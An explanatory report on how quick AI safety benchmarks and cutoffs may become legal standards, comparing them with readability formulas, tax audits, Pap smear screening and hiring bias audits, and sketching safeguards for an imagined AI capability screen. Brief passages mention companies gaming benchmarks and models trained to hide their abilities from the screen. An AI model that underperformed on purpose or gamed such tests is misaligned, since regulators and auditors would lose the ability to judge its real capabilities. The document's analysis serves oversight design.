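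One part of the code works much like a screening test. A developer can do less work on a new model if it is about as safe as an older one that has been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the older one on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities. A low score can therefore help end an investigation early, although the code doesn't name the benchmarks.

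California's SB 53 relies on developers publishing safety information. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer's safety framework must cover governance, risk reduction, cybersecurity and how the company follows national and international standards. Developers also publish a report before releasing a new model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that large developers must disclose their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

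Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this gap and warns that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly egregious conduct. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

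| | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report to the Commission | The code usually expects one, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Optional, but large developers must disclose it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No annual audit |
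| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and a team to check them | An external auditor, by voluntary agreement |

Some numbers in these laws, such as the compute and revenue thresholds, determine which developers are covered. Others define how much harm counts as catastrophic. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer can't measure how many deaths a model will cause, so it needs a proxy, such as a score on a virology test. The laws let the developer choose that proxy.

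A developer's own cutoff can also gain legal force. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises extra safeguards above a certain score could face a penalty for ignoring its promise. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies and reports that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds.

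This gives companies a reason to keep exact scores out of their frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. Anthropic's policy already relies less on yes-or-no thresholds than it did, although the saturation of its tests is enough to explain that change.

### Official tests in China and the United States

In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published numerical limits in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Companies use these requirements for the safety assessment required to register a public chatbot with the authorities.

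Under the 2024 document, a company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the chatbot's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Unsafe answers include political content that conflicts with what the government calls core socialist values.

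The two refusal limits require a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests (sensitivity) and answer at least 95% of harmless ones (specificity). The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful and a chatbot exactly meets both limits, more than 98% of the requests it refuses would be harmless.

China sets a pass mark, but each company writes its own questions, so two companies that both score 96% may have passed tests of very different difficulty. Texas similarly set a minimum readability score and let insurers decide which words to leave out, but the insurers all used the same formula.

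The American test more closely resembles the capability screens that developers run. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to provide up to 30 days of access before release. The developer can decline, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

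That is a sensible use of a screening test, because a flag leads only to a closer look. But outsiders can't assess the test. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not say what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders can't catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard independently.

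Secrecy makes the test harder to game, as it does for the tax authority's audit formula. But if the threshold is too high and the government never asks to see a dangerous model, the public couldn't trace the failure to the test.

### Who is shaping the next tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since 2023, but it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). On 12 October 2026, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". In the same statement, it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

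The AI Security Institute may have more influence through the guidance and software it shares than through any requirements it sets. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guide to evaluation practice in July. The institute also publishes an engineering playbook that links to open-source code and that other organisations can use as a model for their own testing platforms. Software helped turn the four-fifths rule from a rule of thumb into a definition, and common testing software could give some AI tests a similar advantage over tests that are harder to run.

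OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the risks that remain. No single score could settle the questions assessors would face. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff met the conditions they had set themselves. They would also test the safeguards by attacking them with partial knowledge of how they work.

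Four days earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent, with no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree openly.
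- Evaluators must be able to publish their methods and findings, subject to limited redactions.
- Companies must not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators need the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

The forum wants such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", so it is openly trying to create a standard for evaluators rather than models. A company could meet all five conditions and still receive a damning report.

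OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before a report comes out, while the forum would allow only a time-limited process for redacting material such as trade secrets and private information. A delay protects the public if the company repairs the underlying weakness, because attackers don't learn about it before it's fixed. But if the company only blocks the prompts that the assessors used, the final report could describe a problem as fixed when it isn't.

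The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible; level 4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

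The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. A company could do badly in a very thorough audit and well in a shallow one. A buyer who sees "level 2" in a brochure may mistake it for a safety rating, much as one might read an AILuminate grade as a judgement of the whole product.

The table below matches these efforts to the steps by which earlier crude tests spread. All the efforts respond to the fact that outsiders can't simply trust a developer's claims about its own models.

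| | Number or fixed form | Role so far | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's requirements | 90% and 95% pass marks | Assessment for registering a chatbot | Companies' own question banks |
| US cyber benchmark | A secret threshold | Decides which developers the government asks for access | Classified |
| AISI's best practice | No required score | Advice to developers | Open-source testing software |
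| OpenAI's priorities | No score | The company's own policy | Safety cases |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Five conditions | Voluntary, with a few early adopters | A set of standard terms, AEF-1 |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Four assurance levels | A proposal | None yet |

Only the first two have both a number and an official role. The assurance levels could soon have both, because they are already short labels that a contract could require, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing conditions.

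### Why a fixed test may win

The White House accord gives companies very little time. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers, which are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord set no dates for any of this. In December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

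- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its safety team, hires an auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors might use. Existing benchmarks would be an obvious way to fill the gap. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If the companies settle on a convenient set of tests this winter, legislators may later find it easier to copy those tests than to commission better ones, as states did with Flesch's formula.

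Auditors have their own reasons to prefer a numerical score. If an audited model later helped somebody carry out an attack, an auditor could defend a score below a published cutoff more easily than a personal opinion, as Porter argued about officials. Brundage and colleagues also expect that the number of auditors will have to grow rapidly, and inexperienced auditors can apply a checklist more easily than they can judge a safety case. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

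There are also few agreed measures to choose from. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature". The lack of alternatives can favour whichever test comes first, much as the four-fifths rule spread when officials had nothing better to use.

Some benchmarks have become standards without any official decision. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which many researchers accept as the way to measure whether a model produces hateful or toxic language. Researchers kept using it despite its known biases. The benchmark relies on an automatic scoring service, Perspective API, which is due to close, so a law that required the benchmark would soon need a replacement scorer.

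Branford and Kraft also cite the EU AI Act, which they believe requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before high-risk systems can go on sale. This slightly overstates the Act. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of all three and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't specify any benchmarks or minimum scores.

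Companies have reasons to game benchmarks even without a legal requirement. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who admitted that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured ability, and a high score helps sell a model. Companies would have the same reason to game a safety score that a customer or regulator insisted on.

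### Why frontier models may escape it

Insurance regulators adopted a formula that was almost 30 years old, and it still counted syllables accurately. AI tests become outdated much faster. A law that adopted the virology test and its cutoff would already be of little help to a regulator, because the test is saturated. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit can become misleading within "days or weeks", because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* likewise describes itself as a snapshot of current practice.

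But institutions may keep old tests despite rapid change. The EU has kept its compute threshold and England has kept its four-hour limit, even though both have known weaknesses. Rapid progress makes a fixed AI test a bad standard sooner, which may deter some legislators from adopting one, but a test already written into law stays there until someone amends the law.

The small number of AI companies is a better reason to expect a different outcome. The civil rights agencies needed a quick rule because they had too many employers to investigate. The White House accord covers six companies, and METR found twelve with published safety policies. In the invented example based on Kaplow's comparison, writing a careful rule became cheaper only after 500 cases than having experts examine each one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so at those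 prices it would be cheaper for experts to examine every model.

This calculation has two weaknesses. Borrowing an existing benchmark costs much less than writing a careful rule, so the quick test might be cheaper from the start. The comparison also depends on experts having access to the models, which in Britain relies on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when public and company assessments disagree. A regulator without access can only test the public version or read the developer's own scores.

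The laws also favour a flexible approach. They mostly regulate what companies do and disclose, and CSIS observes that the heaviest American proposals failed while moderate ones became law. Requiring a pass mark would probably meet more opposition than requiring a report. But these laws can still bring in a fixed test indirectly. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they follow national and international standards, so a new standard would become relevant in California without any change to the law. In Europe, a company that complies with an official harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. A test in such a standard would be optional, but few companies would choose the harder route of proving compliance another way.

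All this makes a universal pass mark for frontier models fairly unlikely in the next two years. A minimum score for ordinary chatbots is more likely, and it may first appear in a contract. Thousands of buyers, such as schools and hospitals, can't hire a panel of biologists to study a chatbot, and MLCommons already intends its grades partly for them. Some buyers may already require a particular grade, but private contracts are rarely published and nobody seems to have surveyed them.

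### California's early choices

Much depends on how officials apply existing laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines this problem in California. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

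They see this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. In this view, the law deliberately names no test because nobody yet knows which tests deserve legal force.

The report finds that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It predicts that early decisions will shape the state's approach for years. These decisions include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

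The future of quick tests depends most on how precisely the rules describe them. If a company promises in its framework only to "assess biological risk", officials have almost nothing to verify. If officials demand exact tests and cutoffs, they can check compliance easily, but companies may keep running a test after it stops being informative. Incident reports could help correct this by showing which harmful models had passed, much as reporting in a medical screening programme finds missed cases.

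One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that handles incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people there are to write, pass and check these tests, though they don't discredit the report's conclusions.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Several events will help show whether quick checks are becoming official standards. The EU dates in the table come from the National Law Review, which reported in July that the duties for high-risk systems would now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

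| Date | Event | Evidence for fixed tests | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Six companies' internal standards are due | Several adopt the same tests and cutoffs | Each sets out controls without common scores |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems begin | Official standards name a benchmark and minimum score | Standards only explain how to choose and document tests |
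| During 2028 | Illinois audits begin | Auditors rest their conclusions on the same few scores | Auditors use varied methods and explain their judgement |

One sign that quick safety checks are becoming official standards would be a company, buyer or regulator that stops investigating once a model passes, or rejects a failing model without a second look. Another would be a test that stays in a contract or standard after every leading model has reached its cutoff. A growing number of benchmark scores in safety reports would not be enough, because developers can publish dozens of scores and still rely on experts. If a regulator promptly withdrew a saturated test, or stopped a release despite a good score, that would count against the comparison with readability formulas and the four-fifths rule.

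Outsiders may learn little from the first deadline, because the commitments that the White House published in December include announcing a timetable for technical controls but not publishing the internal standards. If the companies keep those standards private, outsiders may not learn which tests the auditors use until the first Illinois audits, and then only if the auditors' reports are public.

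## How can a crude check stay useful after it is adopted?

Officials who write the first AI tests into laws or contracts can borrow safeguards from older tests. Some of the best documented come from tax audits and from cervical cancer screening, where laboratories have long had to look for their own mistakes.

### What a fail and a pass should lead to

A false alarm does less harm if a fail leads only to a closer look. American laboratory rules from 1992 took this approach with the Pap smear, in which a technician examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer. According to CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), a senior pathologist had to confirm every slide that the technician considered abnormal. Laboratories can manage the extra work because abnormal slides are rare. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*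 (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) describes a Montreal laboratory where only about 3% of slides were abnormal.

Passing a crude check should not protect anyone from later questions. In New York City, an employer that has published a bias audit of its hiring software can still face a discrimination claim. Raghavan and Kim argue that legal immunity would encourage firms to manipulate their audits. For example, a firm could add well-qualified applicants from a disadvantaged group to the test data, or use so little data that no difference is statistically significant. No study seems to have measured how much the lack of immunity discourages such manipulation in New York.

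But if passing brings no benefit, firms will avoid any test they can decline. An institution could let firms skip the deep check if they pass, while keeping the right to investigate them later.

### Why an inspector should check some passes

Deep checks of flagged cases can't reveal false passes. In the invented population of 1,000 cases, 830 pass before any gaming, and 20 of those are bad. After 40 more bad cases learn to game the test, 870 pass and 60 are bad. If an inspector gives an accurate deep check to 100 passes chosen at random, the expected number of bad cases is

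- before gaming: 100 × (20 ÷ 830) = 2.4
- after gaming: 100 × (60 ÷ 870) = 6.9

The inspector can also work backwards. Finding 7 bad cases among 100 of the 870 passes suggests about 61 in total.

A single sample of 100 checks can mislead, because it will sometimes find five bad cases before gaming or only four after it. The inspector therefore needs to decide in advance how many bad cases count as a warning. The table shows how often each rule would be wrong.

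| Passes checked | Bad cases that trigger a warning | Chance of a warning without gaming | Chance of missing the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or more | 11% | 31% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 8% | 16% |
| 200 | 9 or more | 3% | 4% |

About 200 deep checks are enough to keep both risks below 5%. At 1,000 each, they cost 200,000, more than the 180,000 the inspector spends on the quick test and the flagged cases together. But the sample hardly needs to grow with the population. For 100,000 cases with the same proportions, about 250 checks would be enough and would add only 1.4% to the cost. A small institution could spread its checks over several years, but it would then discover gaming later.

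The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. FedScoop reports recent samples of roughly 1,500 to 8,000 returns a year. The results take years to arrive. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022.

### When the second look also misses things

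Random checks are only as accurate as the closer examination they rely on. Tax auditors overlook some unpaid tax, so the IRS adjusts for what they probably missed. This raises its estimate of the amount individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why its auditors miss so much, and the IRS gives no margin of error for its estimates.

Laboratories have a similar problem with Pap smears. The 1992 rules required them to recheck a random sample of at least 10% of the slides that each technician had passed. American laboratories that use these rechecks to estimate their sensitivity usually report a figure well above 95%, but Renshaw and colleagues cite large blinded studies that found it was around 80%. The laboratories' estimates are too high because rechecks miss many of the errors they are meant to catch. In one trial, the second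 reader found only 30% of the slides with mild abnormalities that the first reader had missed, and none of those with more serious abnormalities.

Suppose 100 slides are abnormal and the first reader catches 80. The laboratory rechecks every slide that passed and finds 6 of the 20 that the reader missed, or 30%. It then calculates its sensitivity as 80 ÷ 86 = 93%, when the true figure is 80%. If it knew that rechecks find only 30% of missed slides, it could divide 6 by 0.3 to get the 20 missed slides and calculate the correct sensitivity.

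A laboratory can learn how good its rechecks are by planting slides it knows are abnormal. At least two Welsh laboratories did this, according to *Technological advances*, a review of screening in Wales. The Montreal laboratory instead had a second technician look at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds before the full examination, when the abnormal slides were still in the pile, so it could see how many of them the quick look caught. After almost 52,000 smears, it estimated its overall sensitivity at 85% to 88%, but individual technicians ranged from 64% to 100%.

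Another solution is to use a different kind of examination on some of the people who pass. A doctor who examines the cervix directly may see disease that doesn't show up on a slide. *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening* describes a German trial in which doctors did this for 250 randomly chosen women who had passed both screening tests.

Laboratories can also look for missed abnormalities by starting from a known case. When an American laboratory found a serious abnormality, the 1992 rules required it to re-examine any of the patient's slides from the previous five years that had been read as normal. This takes much less work than random checking because the laboratory knows whose slides to check, but it can't find patients whose disease nobody has noticed.

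### Publishing the errors beside the cutoff

People are less likely to misread a score if its error rates appear next to it. For example, a depression questionnaire could list the sensitivity and specificity of its cutoff and the interview method researchers used to measure them.

Laws that require such a note are hard to find. The readability laws and Local Law 144 don't require officials to publish how often the test is wrong, and either requirement would first need a definition of a wrong result. The Pap smear figures also show that such a note can mislead, since a laboratory that published a sensitivity of 95% would have misled its patients more than one that published nothing.

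### Who can change the cutoff, and when it expires

A named official with the power to make exceptions can correct some of a test's mistakes. The Florida Statutes allow the state's insurance regulator to accept lower readability scores and to approve a different test that gives comparable results. The regulator could therefore allow a better formula without waiting for the legislature. The law doesn't require the regulator to publish these decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the exceptions are sensible or merely convenient for insurers.

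Officials may never use such a power. The European Commission, for example, has kept its original compute threshold for AI models. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials, because they must then make a decision even to keep the test.

New York City's bias audits expire after a year. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. That figure is not a compliance rate, because some employers may have stopped using the software and the researchers may have missed some reports. Still, the finding suggests that an expiry date achieves little unless someone checks whether a new audit follows.

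New York's expiry date applies only to the result, not to the method of calculating it. An institution also needs an expiry date for the test itself. Accounting Today's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that some of the risk scores the IRS uses to choose returns for audit had not been updated since 2001.

### Secret questions and the right to object

Keeping a test secret makes its results hard to challenge. The US Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result affects how much capital each bank must hold. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

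In September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes to make its bank stress test more transparent. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board will ask for public comments on its scenarios and models every year, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, so its effects are not yet known.

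Banking groups think public comments will make the test more accurate. Michael Barr, the only board member to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Both could be right, since comments can expose errors in a model, but banks can learn from the same process which assets it treats leniently.

If a test is made of separate questions, a reasonable compromise is for the institution to keep its current questions secret, replace some each year and publish the old ones. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the retired questions, although a firm that failed because of a bad question may have to wait a year to prove it.

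### Deciding how to count missing answers

Institutions should decide how to count missing data before they see any results. The IRS wants few audits to end without a change to the tax bill, because a low rate suggests that it is choosing the right returns to audit. But according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, it counts the bill as changed when the taxpayer doesn't reply. Suppose 100 audits find unpaid tax in 50 cases and nothing in 20, and 30 people don't reply. The IRS would report that 20% of its audits led to no change. If it left out the 30 audits without a reply, the figure would be 20 ÷ 70, or 29%.

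New York City's bias audits leave applicants who didn't give their sex or race out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each group's selection rate if they all belonged to that group:

- lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)
- highest possible rate = (selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

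In an earlier invented example, a tool selected 75 of 300 known women, and 400 applicants didn't state their sex. The true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 11% to 68%. If the auditor also reports that the tool selected 100 of those 400 people, the range narrows to 12.5% to 44%.

Gerchick and colleagues found that, using the widest ranges, the true values of 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. A simple rule would be to accept a pass only if it holds across the whole plausible range.

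### Raghavan and Kim's combined test

Raghavan and Kim would keep comparing groups' selection rates but would add three measures of whether a hiring tool works:

- Predictive validity is how well the tool's predictions match what happened. An auditor might calculate what share of the people it selects do the job well, and what share of good workers it selects.
- Differential validity is how much that accuracy varies between groups.
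- Subgroup calibration is whether the same score means the same thing for each group.

They want auditors to apply these measures before employers start using the tool. At that stage, the developer has data on past workers, including how well they performed. Once employers are using it, nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

Suppose a developer tests a tool on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it selects 300 of each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But 240 of the selected men (80%) did the job well, compared with 150 of the selected women (50%). The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only selection rates.

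Performance records can be biased too. If managers underrated women's work, the 50% might reflect the ratings more than the tool. Selection rates don't depend on managers' ratings, which is one reason Raghavan and Kim would keep them. They would also have developers document where the performance data came from and disclose which applicants, outcomes and cutoffs they chose for the audit.

The proposal is much less simple than the four-fifths rule because it replaces one division with at least four measures. It also requires performance data that a small employer may not have, so it is better suited to companies that sell hiring software to many employers.

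### Ten recommendations for laws that require audits

Raghavan and Kim focus on what auditors should measure. Gerchick and colleagues also consider how the public can find and use the results, and each of their recommendations responds to a problem with New York's audits.

| Recommendation | Problem in New York |
|---|---|
| Put all audits on one official website, and use a standard address on employers' sites | Finding the audits took hundreds of hours |
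| Keep old audits available | Some new audits replaced old ones at the same address |
| Use a standard format that software can read, with the tool's version and dates | 86% of audits gave no identifiable date of first use |
| Cover more groups, such as disabled, pregnant and older applicants | The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity |
| Give auditors more access to the tool | Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed |
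| Show how missing data could change the results | 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants |
| Explain how the auditor combined data, and use employers' real cutoffs | Audits can pool many employers' data and use the median score as a cutoff |
| Set guidelines for auditors' overall conclusions | Some auditors and vendors made claims that the data didn't support |
| Name the people who review the results and explain how the company responds | The law requires no particular response to a bad result |
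| Make employers register an audit before using a tool, with clear penalties | The researchers knew of no enforcement action |

The first three recommendations would cost little and make the others easier to enforce. An official register, for example, would let anyone check how many employers had renewed their 2023 audits. The recommendation on overall conclusions is riskier. Job applicants would understand a clear verdict more easily than a table of ratios, but employers could advertise a favorable one as proof that their software is fair. This recommendation would work best alongside Raghavan and Kim's rule that a pass gives no legal protection.

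Gerchick and colleagues admit that many of the recommendations would be hard to carry out and that even all ten would probably not be enough.

### An imagined AI capability screen

Suppose a regulator wants to know which new AI models could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It writes 300 laboratory problems, and its experts start to worry when a model solves 40% of them. Chance can easily move a score on 300 problems by five points, so the regulator sets the cutoff at 35%.

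Before testing anything, it publishes a page on what a pass does not show. A pass means only that a model solved fewer than 35% of these problems. It is not evidence about chemical weapons, or about what the model could do after more training or with better tools. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of statement for all safety benchmarks. They also advise calling a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, so that readers don't mistake it for the chance of harm in real use.

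If a model reaches the cutoff, experts study it, and only their findings can justify restrictions. The regulator also has to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model solves 90 problems, fails 170 and refuses to attempt 40. If the regulator ignores the refusals, the score is 90 ÷ 260 = 34.6%, which is below the cutoff. If it counts them as solved, the score is 130 ÷ 300 = 43.3%, which is above it. The regulator counts them as solved, because the model might be able to solve those problems, but lets the developer submit a version that doesn't refuse.

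Next, the regulator estimates the screen's sensitivity by running it on ten models that experts have already judged dangerous, including some that developers trained to hide their abilities. If the screen flags eight, the regulator publishes that result beside the cutoff, with a warning that the true sensitivity could be from 44% to 97%.

Random checks are less informative for AI models than for a large population. If 30 models pass in a year and three of them are dangerous, experts who study three randomly chosen passing models have a 28% chance of including a dangerous one. Studying ten raises the chance to 72%. The checks are still useful because a developer that games the screen can't be sure of avoiding the experts.

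A named official may move the cutoff or send a passing model to the experts, but must publish the reasons within two weeks. Each year the regulator replaces 100 of the problems and publishes the ones it removed. A developer can appeal its result to an independent panel that has access to the secret problems.

The screen lapses on 31 December 2028, or earlier if it flags the newest model from every leading developer. After that, all new models from those developers go straight to the experts until the regulator has a replacement. Without this rule, new models would go unchecked once the screen expired, and officials would be tempted to renew it unchanged.

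### Which safeguards keep the test simple?

These measures make a cheap test more expensive, and some bring back the discretion the test was meant to avoid. If officials can waive a cutoff, firms will lobby them for waivers. A regulator that sees only a few dozen models a year might do better to drop the screen and have experts study every model.

Several safeguards add almost no work to individual cases. In a few sentences of its rule, an institution can state that a fail leads to a closer look and that a pass gives no legal protection, and specify how to count missing answers and when the test expires. Publishing error rates also takes little work once somebody has measured them.

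Random checks cost more but add little discretion, because chance decides which cases the inspector examines. They are the best use of a limited budget, since without them an institution can't tell whether the other safeguards are working. Secret questions are worthwhile mainly when firms can prepare for the test and have a lot to gain by passing. Waivers need the most care, and an institution that offers them should publish each one and explain why it was granted.
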